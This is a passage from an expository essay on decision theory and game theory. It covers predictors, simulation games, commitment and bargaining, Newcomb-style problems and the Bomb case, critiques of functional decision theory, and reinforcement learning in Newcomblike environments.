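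By contrast, an incumbent that would fight gets 2 if the rival perfectly forecasts its policy. The results differ because the rival in the earlier version predicts what the incumbent *would* do if the rival entered, and stays out because the incumbent would fight. In the perfect prediction equilibrium, the players foresee the path of play and make no assumptions about situations they do not reach. A promise can work in this theory because keeping it is part of the path, but the incumbent cannot gain from a threat because a successful threat is never carried out. Gauthier's revised account also supports useful assurances and rejects threats, though he argues from what it is rational for a person to carry out.

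### Paying to look

A player may have to pay to examine another player. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice can entrust her savings of $100,000 to a company's AI system. If the company has made the system cooperate with her, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has made it defect, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice expects to be cheated, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

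The company then shares part of the program's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the program and find out what it will do. The program cannot react to being simulated. In the new equilibrium, Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it. The company makes it defect with probability 7%.

Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If the program cooperates, the company gains $25,000. If it defects, the company gains $150,000 in the one case out of six when Alice does not simulate, which is also $25,000 on average. Alice gets $16,250 on average either way. If she simulates, she gains $25,000 in 93% of cases and always pays the $7,000 fee. If she trusts blindly, she avoids the fee but loses her savings in 7% of cases.

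A lower simulation fee makes the company defect less, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She has to simulate just often enough to leave the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and that frequency depends only on the company's payoffs. At a fee of $1,000, the company defects only 1% of the time. The old equilibrium, in which the company usually defects and Alice walks away, remains possible at a fee of $7,000.

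Being able to predict someone is not always an advantage. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the second player whatever the first one does. Without any forecasting, the second player goes Left and the first goes Down, so the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. Now suppose someone pays the first player to simulate the second, so that it always simulates before choosing its best reply. It goes Down if it foresees Left, which gives the second player 1, and Up if it foresees Right, which gives the second player 2. The second player therefore goes Right. Setting the subsidy aside, the first player now gets 1 instead of 2, and would have been better off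 without the ability to simulate.

Economists call a player in the second player's position a *Stackelberg leader*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's work on firms that commit before their competitors respond. Because the second player is predictable, it benefits from choosing Right, even though Left would be better against any fixed choice by its opponent. The first player could avoid this by refusing to look. In other games, simulation hurts both players, because they can cooperate only if the simulated player can keep something private.

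### Two commitments at once

In Armstrong's reading, the predictor is a follower who forecasts the other player's policy and makes her best reply to it. But she may be able to make commitments of her own, and the other player may be able to forecast them. In the entry game, the rival could adopt a policy of entering without forecasting what the incumbent will do. An incumbent that foresaw this would do better to accept the entry, because a policy of fighting would not deter the rival. Each firm would like the other to have to take its policy as given.

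Suppose two players each demand a share of $100. If their demands total $100 or less, each gets what they demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A stubborn player always demands $80. A flexible player predicts the other's demand and demands the rest, or $50 if the other is also flexible.

| | Against a stubborn player | Against a flexible player |
|---|---|---|
| A stubborn player gets | $0 | $80 |
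| A flexible player gets | $20 | $50 |

If everyone else is flexible, a player earns more by being stubborn. Flexible players never waste money, but their readiness to settle for $20 makes demanding $80 worthwhile. If players meet at random and tend to switch to whichever policy earns more, stubbornness spreads until 60% of them are stubborn. At that point both kinds of player earn $32 on average, less than the $50 everyone earned when all were flexible. In 36% of meetings, both players are stubborn and the $100 is wasted.

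Players can protect themselves from stubborn opponents by insisting on at least $50. A stubborn player who meets only such players gets nothing, so stubbornness cannot spread among them. But when nobody is stubborn, flexible players do just as well as those who insist on $50, so nothing stops their numbers from growing. Once they make up more than five eighths of the population, a stubborn newcomer who demands $80 earns more than $50 on average. Against that newcomer, a flexible player gets $20, while a player who insists on $50 gets nothing.

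Parfit's threatener and threat-ignorer on the island are in the same position as two stubborn players, but they have much more to lose. Schelling warned that bargainers who bind themselves to incompatible positions can fail to reach an agreement.

Better forecasting does not determine which player should accept less. If two players each ask for whatever the other leaves, any division of the $100 is consistent with perfect forecasts, and two programs that simulated each other to find the answer would run forever. Program equilibrium does not single out a division either. Halpern and Pass note that it can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. In this game neither player can guarantee itself anything, because the other could demand the full $100, so every division meets the condition, including those that leave one player with almost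 nothing.

The policy view has the same difficulty. Whether an agent should refuse an unfair demand depends on why the other player is making it. If she demanded $80 because she foresaw that the agent would settle for $20, a policy of refusing would have changed her demand. If she would have demanded $80 from anyone, refusing only loses the agent $20. The agent may see the same demand in both cases, so its best policy depends on how likely it thought each kind of player was before it saw the demand.

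### After a mistaken forecast

An incumbent with a policy of fighting averages 1.8 when the rival's forecast is right 90% of the time. In one game out of ten, the rival enters by mistake, and the incumbent can then get 0 by fighting or 1 by accepting. Armstrong's reading explains why incumbents with this policy earn more on average, but not what an incumbent should do once the rival has entered. A player who follows subgame perfection accepts, while one who keeps to the best policy fights. Kavka raised the same difficulty about a nation whose deterrent has failed.

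Armstrong acknowledges that critics of FDT judge the branch in which the forecast failed, while its defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" does not settle which of them is correct. He regards this as one of the oldest disputes in game theory, over whether to honour a commitment once doing so no longer benefits the agent. Treating the predictor as a player shows that the problem can arise with any firm that predicts its competitors well, so decision theorists did not create it by imagining strange beings.

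The formal theories do not resolve it, because they give the incumbent no such choice. A program that has read its opponent's code carries out its instructions, and its owner cannot step in. In a perfect prediction equilibrium, every forecast is correct. The program that Alice simulates cannot change its action afterwards. Halpern and Pass's firms do have to respond to a leak, but they lose nothing by suing a firm that is about to sue, since suing always brings a reward.

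## Does earning more show that a strategy is rational?

Both sides can agree that, if a rival forecasts well enough, an incumbent that would fight entry earns more on average than one that would accept it. They disagree about whether this gives the firm any reason to fight once a rival has entered. Defenders of the policy view think it does, because a theory of rational choice should help agents get what they want, and agents with the better policy get more of it.

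### The argument from earnings

The argument began as a taunt. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. We can spell it out like this:

1. Agents who take one box foreseeably end up richer, on average, than agents who take both.
2. If one way of choosing foreseeably leaves agents poorer than another, and they care only about money, then it is not rational to choose that way.
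3. So it is not rational to take both boxes.

Two-boxers accept the first premise and reject the second. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, take the one-boxers' millions to show instead that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding them for being irrational. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, adds that two-boxers never turned down a million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had." He says the predictor *pre-rewards* taking one box, since she pays before the choice and the choice does not cause the payment.

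Gallow (2021) develops this reply in *Riches and Rationality*, through a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer concludes that we should judge an agent's rationality by how much wealth it creates in the long run, not by how much it has. An heir who gives away $1,000 of her million is still richer than someone who starts with nothing and earns $1,000, but copying her is not a way to make money.

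Lewis did not think the reply refuted one-boxers. He asked whether a predictor could treat followers of EDT the way Newcomb's predictor treats followers of CDT, by filling the opaque box exactly when she expects the choice that EDT forbids. If she could, both sides would have to admit that being rational can make people poor.

He found that the predictor couldn't, unless she took them by surprise, because EDT recommends a choice once the agent knows that she will reward it. Let *m*₁ be the probability that the box is full if the agent takes only that box, and *m*₂ the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. EDT forbids taking both when *m*₁ exceeds *m*₂ by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. But then the predictor fills the box for agents who take both, so *m*₁ is close to zero and *m*₂ is close to one, which is a contradiction. If the difference is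 less than 0.001, EDT forbids taking one box, so she fills the box for agents who take one. Then *m*₁ is close to one and *m*₂ is close to zero, which is also a contradiction. If the difference is exactly 0.001, EDT forbids neither choice, so she never fills the box and the difference is zero, which is again a contradiction.

Lewis therefore called the dispute a standoff, in which one-boxers and two-boxers can go on disagreeing about whether the one-boxers' riches prove anything. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

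A similar contradiction protects the policy view. If a predictor promised to reward whichever policy was worse by the agent's prior, and the prior took account of the promise, that policy would no longer be worse. EDT loses its protection when the boxes are transparent. Before looking, an EDT follower can foresee that people who would take only the large box, even when they see it is full, will be richer. After looking, she takes both boxes anyway, so one-boxers can taunt her too for being poorer.

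### When the agent can see that the sacrifice buys nothing

In the original problem, everyone faces boxes that look the same. A one-boxer can therefore say that she and the two-boxer were in the same situation, as far as either could tell, and that she did better. This argument is harder to make when the boxes are transparent.

Under rule B of Transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the large box if she predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one empty. Suppose she is right 99% of the time. She meets 1,000 agents who would leave the small box behind if the large one were empty but take both if it were full, and 1,000 agents who always take both.

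| What the agent sees | Would leave the small box if the large one is empty | Always takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Large box full | 990 agents get $1,001,000 each | 10 agents get $1,001,000 each |
| Large box empty | 10 agents get nothing | 990 agents get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,990 | $11,000 |

Among agents who see the same thing, those who always take both boxes never do worse, and they do $1,000 better when the large box is empty. Yet on average they are $979,990 poorer. The players here can sort themselves by what they see, whereas in the original problem only someone who could see inside the opaque box could sort them this way. A follower of EDT who rejects Lewis's reply in the original problem accepts it here, so the reply wins more support when the agent can see that its sacrifice gains it nothing.

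Defenders of the policy view answer that sorting the agents by what they see leaves out most of the strategy's effect, which is that 990 agents instead of 10 find the box full. A doctor who studied only people who were already ill would similarly miss the benefit of a vaccine that prevents illness. But a patient who falls ill despite the vaccine has nothing more to give up for it, while the ten unlucky agents can still choose to keep or give up $1,000.

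As the predictor becomes more accurate, fewer agents have to make the sacrifice, and with a perfect predictor nobody does. Critics of the policy view therefore need a predictor that can make mistakes. Their case is most vivid when mistakes are extremely rare and the sacrifice is terrible.

### Bomb

MacAskill describes such a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A woman has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the woman to forecast her choice, planning to put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right and to leave that box empty if it was Left. The predictor left a note explaining that she forecast Right, so the bomb is there. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The woman is the last person in the universe, has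 a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

FDT recommends Left. Let *V* be the value of her life in dollars. If her policy is to take Left, she dies only when the predictor is wrong, so she loses 10⁻²⁴ × *V* on average. If her policy is to take Right, she loses $100. Left is therefore the better policy as long as

*V* < $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶,

which is about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If she values her life at $10 million, the risk costs her 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. She could refuse to put any finite price on her life, but people accept far larger risks than this to save $100.

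This calculation treats "take Left" as a single policy, though she might choose differently depending on whether she sees a bomb. A reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out that the essay doesn't specify what the simulated woman sees. If the simulated woman sees no bomb, the real woman's best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. The predictor then almost always leaves Left empty, and she pays $100 only when the predictor is wrong. UDT then implies, as MacAskill argues, that she should take Right when she sees the bomb.

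A disagreement arises only if the predictor forecasts what the woman would do *on seeing a bomb*. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) gives a version that makes this explicit. A woman who would then take Right nearly always finds a bomb and pays $100. One who would take Left nearly always finds Left empty and pays nothing. The second woman's choice to take a box with a bomb in it is off-path in all but one case in a trillion trillion, and the threshold is still $10²⁶.

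#### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of each action's payoff, it should choose the action with the highest payoff. The woman knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so by this principle she should take Right, as followers of CDT and EDT do. MacAskill thinks that FDT's advice here is much less plausible than even the worst advice of the other two theories. Pointing out that nobody is ever completely certain doesn't answer the objection, because he could restate the principle for near certainty.

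Demski, in comments on the essay, compares the woman to a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The gambler may regret the result, but he was right to bet. The comparison supports the policy as judged in advance. It is less helpful once the woman sees the bomb, because she still has a decision to make and a gambler who has lost does not. She is more like a gambler who has lost but can still leave without paying, and nobody is left alive to collect the debt.

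Demski thinks it is fair to judge the woman's policy across all runs of Bomb, because the problem's description includes the predictor's error rate. If a trillion trillion women follow the policy of taking Left, about one burns to death and the rest save $100. MacAskill's supporters can accept this and still say that the woman at the box knows she is the one who will burn if she takes Left.

MacAskill doubts that judging choices by a prior makes sense even in ordinary cases. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill says avocado is the better choice by that person's prior, yet the person should obviously eat hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever one the person turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where what the woman would do on seeing the bomb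 also affects the cases in which she doesn't see one.

#### A sacrifice that follows a benefit

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeats MacAskill's objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) and adds his own case, in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time forecasts whether each person, thirty years after waking, would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. She wakes only the people she expects to do it. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT tells a man who has been awake for thirty years to cut off his leg, which makes no sense because he is already awake.

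If *W* is the value of waking up and *c* is the harm of losing the leg, a man who would cut gets 0.999(*W* − *c*) on average, and a man who would refuse gets 0.001*W*. Cutting is the better policy unless losing the leg would cancel about 99.9% of the value of waking. This is Parfit's hitchhiker with a greater loss and a longer delay. A man who cuts off his leg has almost certainly had thirty years of life because he was willing to do it, while the woman who takes Left gets nothing. Someone could therefore think that the man should cut off his leg but that the woman should take Right.

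Bentham's Bulldog rejects the reply that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. He objects that a selfish copy wouldn't care about the real person. He also says that he knows he is conscious, and that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. But an unconscious simulation that copied his reasoning would also conclude "I am conscious".

### Which earnings count?

The argument from earnings works only if the difference in earnings comes from the strategy itself. In an example based on one of MacAskill's, a predictor knows only whether people are Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. She fills the opaque box for every Scot and leaves it empty for everyone else. Out of 1,000 Scots, 900 take one box, and out of 1,000 English people, 100 do. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But nobody's policy affects the forecast, so each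 one-boxer would have earned $1,000 more with a policy of taking both.

MacAskill uses predictors like this to argue that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, and that this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT. Demski replies that it is far from clear that anyone should take one box when the forecast is this crude.

The distinction also answers one of Bentham's Bulldog's objections. He says that in the Smoking Lesion problem, followers of EDT end up healthiest on average because they are less likely to smoke. This is true only if the lesion is rarer among them. If 10% of the followers of every theory have it, each group gets cancer equally often, and followers of EDT miss the pleasure of smoking. If the lesion makes people less likely to follow EDT, then EDT's followers are healthier, but getting someone else to follow it would not protect her from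 cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If she might carry a gene for cancer, he would hope she followed EDT, because that would be evidence that she doesn't carry it. In practice he would not want her to follow any of these theories, because rough rules of thumb are much easier to compute. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never settle whether they are judging acts, agents or decision procedures, which leaves it unclear what "gets the most utility" means.

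Schwarz would instead measure success by comparing how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. By that measure, selfish followers of CDT usually do better than selfish followers of FDT. He admits he cannot prove that this is the right measure.

#### Procreation

Schwarz's Procreation case seems to count against FDT even when earnings are compared over a whole lifetime. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist.

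Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60, and not existing 0. Let *q* be the probability that his father's choice depended on what FDT recommends. Having children is worth 60. Having none is worth 100(1 − *q*), because with probability *q* he would not exist. So FDT recommends having children when *q* is above 40%. A follower of CDT with the same sort of father has no children and gets 100.

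One reader of Schwarz's essay replied that the comparison is unfair because the two men face different payoffs. The follower of CDT is alive to enjoy a happy life without children only because his father did what FDT recommends and had a child. Another reader doubted that the case is possible, since the father's existence would have to depend on the grandfather's choice in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs a reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Procreation does show that FDT can recommend a worse life to an agent because of a benefit that came from someone else's choice. Someone who judges only the agent's own policy need not accept that recommendation.

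#### A smaller transparent problem

A reader of Schwarz's essay also suggested a version of Transparent Newcomb without the million dollars. In Schwarz's retelling, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she hadn't worked out that FDT would require him to return the $9. FDT does require this, because having $11 is better than having $10. Most people would probably keep the $20.

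Which policy earns more depends on how well Alice can predict him. Suppose that she asks for money back only if she paid $20, and is right with probability *r*. A man who would return the $9 averages 10 + *r* dollars, and a man who would keep it averages 20 − 10*r*. Returning the money is the better policy only when *r* is above 10/11, or about 91%. The policy view therefore agrees with the ordinary judgement if Alice is merely a good judge of people, and disagrees only if she is almost never wrong. Even then, returning the money earns at most a dollar more on average.

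#### Does FDT recommend anything?

Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT cannot earn anything because it gives no definite advice. FDT's formula requires the agent to know which other processes would change if its own procedure gave a different output. MacAskill illustrates the difficulty with a foreign calculator that, unlike an ordinary one, prints a minus sign before positive results and none before negative ones. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what people take the sign to mean.

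*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) treats the connection between agent and predictor as a given part of the problem. A prediction that a calculator will answer 76 when asked for 34 + 42 depends on addition, just as the calculator's answer does. That assumption doesn't tell us what to do when the connection is in doubt. Demski replies by falling back on UDT, which needs only the probability of each outcome under each policy. All the averages in this section use these probabilities, so the objection damages FDT's formula more than it damages the argument from earnings.

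### Fair problems

No theory earns the most in every problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that someone could always pay people simply for using a rival theory. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures anyone who believes in FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The draft that Schwarz refereed used the phrase "actual and counterfactual behavior", which explicitly includes off-path choices. Yudkowsky had already discussed in *Timeless Decision Theory* whether it is fair for outcomes to depend on an agent's decisions in this way.

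We can test whether a problem is fair by replacing the agent with one that follows a different theory but would make the same choice in every situation. If the payoff can change, the problem is unfair because it rewards the theory rather than the choices. The torture law fails this test, while Bomb, Transparent Newcomb and the game with L and R pass it. In the game with L and R, the predictor pays $100 to anyone who would pick b, whatever their reason. Demski observes that a single-player game tree cannot represent an unfair problem.

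Bentham's Bulldog thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair. He imagines a predictor who, like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, gives a million dollars only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If that is unfair to one-boxers, he argues, then Newcomb's problem is unfair to two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that his predictor pays for behaviour in a *different* dilemma. But we can combine the two dilemmas by supposing that an agent will face Newcomb's problem with probability ε and otherwise meet Bentham's Bulldog's predictor. If both predictors are perfect, a policy of taking one box is worth 1,000,000ε dollars, and a policy of taking both is worth 1,000ε + 1,000,000(1 − ε) dollars. Taking both is better when ε is below about 50.03%.

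A UDT agent that expected his offer more often than Newcomb's problem would therefore become a two-boxer and collect the million. It does badly only if its prior gave the offer too little weight. The torture law is different, because no change of policy would protect a believer in FDT from it. But whether a payment counts as part of "the dilemma at hand" depends on where we draw the dilemma's boundaries.

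#### Is it fair to pay for choices that nobody makes?

Those who think it is fair to pay agents for choices they never carry out can point out that any agent with the right policy can get the payment, whatever decision theory it follows. Such payments are also common. An employer pays a night guard partly for what he would do if a burglar came, even on nights when nobody comes. If the employer could tell that the guard would run away, she would hire someone else, and he would have little reason to complain that she was judging him by something he had not done.

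Schwarz replies that the two sides have no neutral definition of fairness. A follower of CDT can say that a problem is fair only if the outcome depends on what the agent can now affect. This rules out Newcomb's problem, because the agent can't affect what is in the opaque box. A follower of EDT can say that the relevant dependence is evidential, and by that standard EDT will often earn more than FDT.

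In the game with L and R, an agent that considers only its open options misses the $100 off-path payment, and it could become eligible only by giving up its view of rational choice. The predictor doesn't ask which theory the agent holds, but the payment in effect depends on it. Defenders of the policy view can reply that followers of any bad theory are in the same position. People who accepted a theory that required burning their money would lose by obeying it, and nobody would call that unfair. But they would lose the money through something they do, whereas the agent in the game plays L, which is the right move on either view, and misses the $100 because of a choice it never gets to make. Someone who already accepts the policy view will think that this makes no difference.

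### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

Lewis's reply works because two-boxers never had the option of taking a million. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a follower of CDT loses money even though he could decline the offer and lose nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy. The buyer knows that her predictions are 75% accurate.

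Whichever box he buys contains $3 with a probability of only 25%, so he loses

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

on average. EDT tells him to buy neither. CDT tells him to treat the contents as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted that he would buy the first box or the second, and *p*₀ the probability that she predicted neither. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box is full with a probability of at least one half. By CDT's calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, and he buys a box. As soon as he has paid, he expects to find it empty and regrets buying it.

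Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers. The purchase he pays to avoid is an off-path choice, since it never happens. But it costs him money only because he foresees it and pays to prevent it, not because a predictor rewards or punishes choices he never makes.

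The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer still values one of them at $1.05 or more, while the one he buys is worth 94.5 cents on average. He could toss a coin, but CDT never rates this as strictly better than picking a box. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one, which would give a CDT buyer a causal reason not to randomise.

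Other defences change the theory. If the buyer followed the policy he would have chosen on Monday, he would keep his 20 cents, but he would still buy a box if he had only one decision to make. He could instead consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. He would then buy nothing and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but accept that a substantially modified version might survive.

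Oesterheld and Conitzer's result doesn't settle the dispute about off-path choices. The seller is a straight predictor in Armstrong's sense, because he forecasts which box the buyer will buy and chooses before he can see her response. A follower of EDT refuses his offer but still takes both boxes in Transparent Newcomb, even if she would have paid to commit herself to one box before looking. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't regard this change of mind as a strong objection to EDT, because she has learned something in between. The CDT buyer learns nothing comparable between Monday and Tuesday.

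### What each side would have to show

Defenders of the policy view would have to show that an agent should care about outcomes in situations it knows it is not in. The averages alone do not establish this, because opponents accept the averages but deny that they matter at the moment of choice. It would help to find a loss like the CDT buyer's that affects every agent that considers only the options still open to it, whatever theory it uses to compare them. An agent that takes $1,000 from beside an empty box has not suffered such a loss, because it has taken the better of its two options.

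Their opponents would have to explain why we should compare agents only within the same situation, when the agents' strategies largely determine which situations they meet. They would also have to accept that, under Guaranteed Payoffs, Parfit's traveller should keep his $1,000 once he is in town, because he then knows exactly what paying and refusing will bring. Anyone who thinks that he should pay and that the woman in Bomb should take Right needs a different principle. Gauthier's comparison with having made no commitment separates the two cases, because the traveller is better off even after paying than he would have been without his promise, while the woman would die if she took Left. But the comparison applies only to agents who have adopted a plan, which she never did.

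## Can unexecuted choices be forecast and learned?

The calculations in the debate over earnings give the predictor an accuracy, often 99%, and assume that she can be right about a choice nobody makes. If a driver leaves a traveller in the desert because she expects him to refuse to pay, he never gets the chance to refuse, so nothing that happens later shows whether she was right. Yet an agent can gain from an off-path choice only if the predictor can somehow find out what that choice would be. An agent that learns from experience has a similar problem, because it never makes the choice and so never sees the result.

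### What makes the forecast right

If the agent is a computer program, what it returns for a given input is a definite fact, even if the real program will never receive that input. The predictor can find out what it does when the large box is empty by running the code on that input. But she has to supply the whole input. A program with a memory might walk away from an empty box or take the $1,000 beside it, depending on what had happened to it earlier. Until she specifies that history, the question of what it would do may have several answers.

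A driver who studies a traveller's face is trying to read his disposition, because she has no code to run. Her forecast is right if that disposition would lead him to act as she expects. But a disposition can be less definite than a program. The traveller may never have thought about whether he would pay, and he might pay if he arrived rested but refuse if he arrived tired. In that case, there may be no fact for her to learn beyond the probability that he would pay.

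Agents that choose at random raise the same issue. *How to formalize predictors*, an online discussion post, discusses what a predictor learns about Bob, who decides by tossing a coin. The predictor might learn that the odds are even, see one choice drawn at random with those odds, or learn which choice Bob will actually make. Bob never makes an off-path choice, so for such a choice the predictor can learn only the odds or see a random draw. A reader of the post imagined a being that could work out how the coin would land from the movements of Bob's hand and the air currents. Even that being would have to specify how a toss that never happens would have begun.

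A predictor who knows the exact odds can leave the agent without a best strategy. Suppose that in the original Newcomb's problem she fills the opaque box unless the agent is certain to take both. An agent that takes one box with probability *p* then averages $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), as long as *p* is above zero. Every reduction in *p* earns it a little more, but at zero its payoff drops to $1,000. The post therefore prefers to let the predictor draw a sample of the agent's choice in a particular situation. For Transparent Newcomb, she samples what the agent does on seeing both boxes full. If the agent would leave the small box with probability *p*, and takes both whenever it finds the large one empty, it averages

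1,000 + 1,000,000*p* − 1,000*p*²

dollars. This rises all the way to *p* = 1, so the best strategy is the same as for an agent that cannot randomise.

### What a record of correct forecasts can show

A predictor who can't read an agent's code or face can extrapolate from how people have behaved. Agents can likewise judge the predictor by her past accuracy. In the original Newcomb's problem, her record is good evidence because the agent faces the same choice whatever she forecast, and its choice shows whether she was right. In Transparent Newcomb, her forecast determines what the agent sees, so some of her forecasts are never tested.

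Under rule A, the predictor fills the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose she meets 1,000 agents, and 500 of them would do so. She fills the box for 300 of those 500, and all 300 take only the large box. The other 700 agents find it empty, including 200 who would have taken only the large box if it had been full, but nobody sees those 200 mistakes. Her visible record is therefore 300 correct forecasts out of 300, although her accuracy across all 1,000 agents is 80%.

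The untested forecasts are more costly to the predictor under rule B, because she fills the large box for agents she expects to walk away from an empty one. Suppose she fills it for 400 out of 1,000 agents, but 100 of the 400 would have taken the $1,000 if the large box had been empty. The other 600 find it empty and take the $1,000, as she expected. Her visible record is again perfect, yet she has paid $100 million to agents that did not meet her condition. An agent that only appears willing to walk away receives as much as one that would, and its behaviour never reveals the difference.

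She could check by showing an empty box to a random 1% of the agents she would otherwise have rewarded. That would test the right forecasts, but only by giving those agents some chance of facing the choice. They would also have to be unable to recognise the test, or they might walk away only during the test.

Watching an agent for longer does not solve the problem. In the game with L and R, agents with the strategies (L, a) and (L, b) both play L every time, so observing more rounds does not help to distinguish them. Their behaviour in other games may help. A traveller who has kept expensive promises for twenty years will probably keep his promise to the driver in the desert. But this prediction assumes that he treats this promise like the others, and if the driver leaves him behind, she never finds out whether he would have kept it.

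### Forecasts that have to come true

Having the predictor forecast only what really happens might remove the difficulty. Suppose she fills the large transparent box exactly when the agent *will in fact* take only that box. A forecast is then consistent if the agent sees the resulting box and does what she forecast.

| Strategy | If she fills the large box, the agent | If she leaves it empty, the agent | Consistent forecasts |
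|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave the small box | leaves the small box | leaves the small box | one: "leaves the small box" |
| Always take both | takes both | takes both | one: "takes both" |
| Take both if full, leave the small box if empty | takes both | leaves the small box | none |
| Leave the small box if full, take both if empty | leaves the small box | takes both | two |

The third row is the circular case that made rules A and B necessary. Tossing a coin doesn't help the predictor much. If she fills the box half the time, the agent leaves the small box half the time, so she can correctly forecast how often it will leave it. But the agent takes both boxes whenever she fills the box and leaves the small one whenever she doesn't, so she gets every round wrong.

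Any forecast the predictor makes about the agent in the fourth row will be correct. If she fills the large box, the agent takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. If she leaves it empty, the agent takes both and gets $1,000. So even if the agent knows its strategy and her accuracy, it cannot work out what it will earn.

Rules A and B avoid both problems because what the agent would do in one specified situation doesn't depend on how the predictor then responds. However, the predictor's forecast may concern something that never happens, which makes it hard to test.

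### Learning from the rewards of single acts

*Reinforcement learning* is the study of programs that learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. The standard theory assumes that the environment responds only to what the program does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. Its example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving probably comes out ahead because it prevents accidents. But if many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut them off. Trips then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Choosing at random therefore measures the value of driving carefully when other drivers can't count on it, which differs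 from the value of always driving carefully.

Bell and colleagues model such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes*. Each process has a finite set of states the agent can be in, a finite set of actions, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, π) gives the next state *s′*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*, π) gives the reward. Both functions may involve chance and, unlike in an ordinary decision process, may depend on the agent's policy π. Both have values even for actions that π never takes, so the model can represent what an agent would receive for an act that its policy rules out.

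In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability *p* with which the agent's policy takes only that box. The opaque box holds 10 if she fills it, and the transparent one holds 5. Taking one box is worth 10*p* on average and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5, so under any fixed policy taking both looks better by 5. The average for the whole policy is

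*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

A *value-based* learner estimates the reward from each action in each state, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. If it settles on taking one box, it learns from its occasional experiments that taking both gives 5 more reward. It then takes both more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner's average reward falls from 10 towards 5.

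The general result concerns two forms of ratifiability. Let *q*π(*a* | *s*) be the true expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s* while following policy π. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* on a set of states if, in each of those states, every action it might take has the highest *q*π available. It is *weakly ratifiable* if, in each of those states, the actions it might take all have the same *q*π, even if an action it never takes has a higher one. Any policy that doesn't randomise is weakly ratifiable, including the policy of taking one box.

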